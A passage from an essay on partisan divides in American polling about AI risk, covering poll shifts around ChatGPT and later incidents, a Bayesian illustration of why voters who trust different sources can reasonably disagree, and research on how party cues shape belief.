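| Period | Answer | Change among Republicans | Change among Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to August 2023, which includes the release of ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | About +13 points | +15 points |
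| August 2023 to June 2025 | The same (Pew) | −9 points | +5 points |
| Early 2026 to summer 2026, which includes the announcement of Mythos | AI will have a negative impact on the country (Annenberg) | −2 points | −4 points |
| The same | Oppose a local data centre (Annenberg) | +15 points | +12 points |

After ChatGPT appeared, concern grew by similar amounts in both parties, as you would expect if people were learning from the same event. Between 2023 and 2025, the parties moved in opposite directions. The tech right allied with Trump in those years, which may have made Republicans view AI more favorably. Republicans may also have felt safer once their party was in office. The polls are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

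In 2026, supporters of the two parties shifted in the same direction most clearly on data centres. But fear that AI would harm the country did not rise in either party after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the small falls could be due to chance.

Annenberg finished its second survey on 19 July, before the public knew the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters and Ipsos asked the best repeated question for the months after that, about AI threatening humankind, and found no overall rise in worry. So there is no good evidence that worry rose in both parties after that summer's events.

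This is not evidence that party loyalty kept people from responding. Weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, most people in the Engagious groups had not heard of it, so it could not have changed their minds. Many others already believed AI could threaten humankind, so they would have given the same answer even if the attack had made them more worried. To detect such a change, pollsters would have to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, both before and after the next serious incident.

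### Why reasonable people can disagree

People who trust different sources can reason well and still reach very different conclusions. If a future poll found a 40-point gap between the parties on whether AI could escape human control, the gap alone would not show that people in either party had stopped thinking.

Two hypothetical voters, Anna and Ben, both put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 4, or 20%. Both read a warning from Amodei. Anna thinks company leaders rarely frighten people about their own products unless they mean it, so she considers the warning four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her odds rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. Ben thinks AI companies talk about danger to get rules that hurt their rivals, and that Amodei would probably say much the same if AI were safe. He considers the warning only 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real, so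 his odds rise to 1.25 to 4, or about 24%.

Anna and Ben now differ by 26 points, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Ben's suspicion has some basis, since even some people who fear AI distrust the companies building it. If Anna's view of AI companies is common among Democrats and Ben's is common among Republicans, polls will show a large gap between the parties.

A party leader's opinion can also be evidence. Few voters have time to read technical reports on AI, while a president has advisers and secret briefings. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes partisans in the 2021 experiment as treating their leader's position and the opposing arguments as two separate pieces of evidence. A sensible person treats advice from two people who disagree in roughly the same way.

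Cohen's students also showed some good sense in using party labels, rating a policy higher when its supporters seemed to be going against their usual bias. When Republicans supported the policy, for example, students of both political leanings rated the generous version 4.94 on average and the stringent version 3.70. People have reason to give more weight to a claim that doesn't suit the person making it. By the same logic, a warning about AI from a Republican senator should count for more than the same warning from a Democrat who is running against Trump.

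How someone came to hold a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. A child who believes that smoking causes cancer only because her mother told her so is still right. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. AI could still be dangerous even if every worried Democrat feared it only because Trump had called the danger a hoax, and it could still be safe even if Andreessen's optimism came entirely from his investments.

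How people formed a belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a million people each looked into AI separately and became worried, their agreement would be impressive, but it would add almost nothing if they were all repeating the same speech. The size of a majority in a poll is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, whichever party the majority belongs to.

### When trust is only loyalty

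The defence of Anna and Ben assumes that they have some reason to trust one source more than another, such as its record, its expertise or what it stands to gain. If Ben trusts Trump about AI only because Trump leads his party, the defence fails. A statement is evidence about AI only if the speaker would probably have said something else had the facts been different, and Trump's position as party leader alone gives Ben no reason to think he would have.

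Barber and Pope found that many Republicans followed Trump whichever position he took. On the minimum wage, these Republicans could say that Trump shares their values and has thought about the subject more than they have. That is a respectable reason to follow him on policy, but a much worse one on a factual question such as whether an AI system can escape from a laboratory, because sharing their values does not make him a good judge of the facts.

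Trust can also become circular. People in Kahan's experiment judged a climate scientist's expertise by whether he agreed with them. Someone who doubts AI risk and judges experts this way distrusts Amodei because he warns of catastrophe, then dismisses the warning because it comes from him, so no evidence he offers could change their mind.

People are also bad at noticing when they are following their party. Cohen's students said that the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinions most. They said the parties' positions had mattered little, even though those positions had almost entirely determined their opinions. Asking Republicans and Democrats whether they follow their party on AI is therefore unlikely to show whether they do.

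Their behaviour is a better guide, and some of it suggests that party alone does not determine whom they trust on AI. In the first round of the Engagious tests, one of the warnings that failed to convince conservatives came from Musk, a major Republican donor. If they trusted people simply for being on their side, his name should have helped. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and Musk's warning was presented together with those of Altman and Amodei. In the small survey taken just after Trump's posts, far fewer Republicans approved of his AI policy than of his work as president, so their trust in him does not fully extend to AI either.
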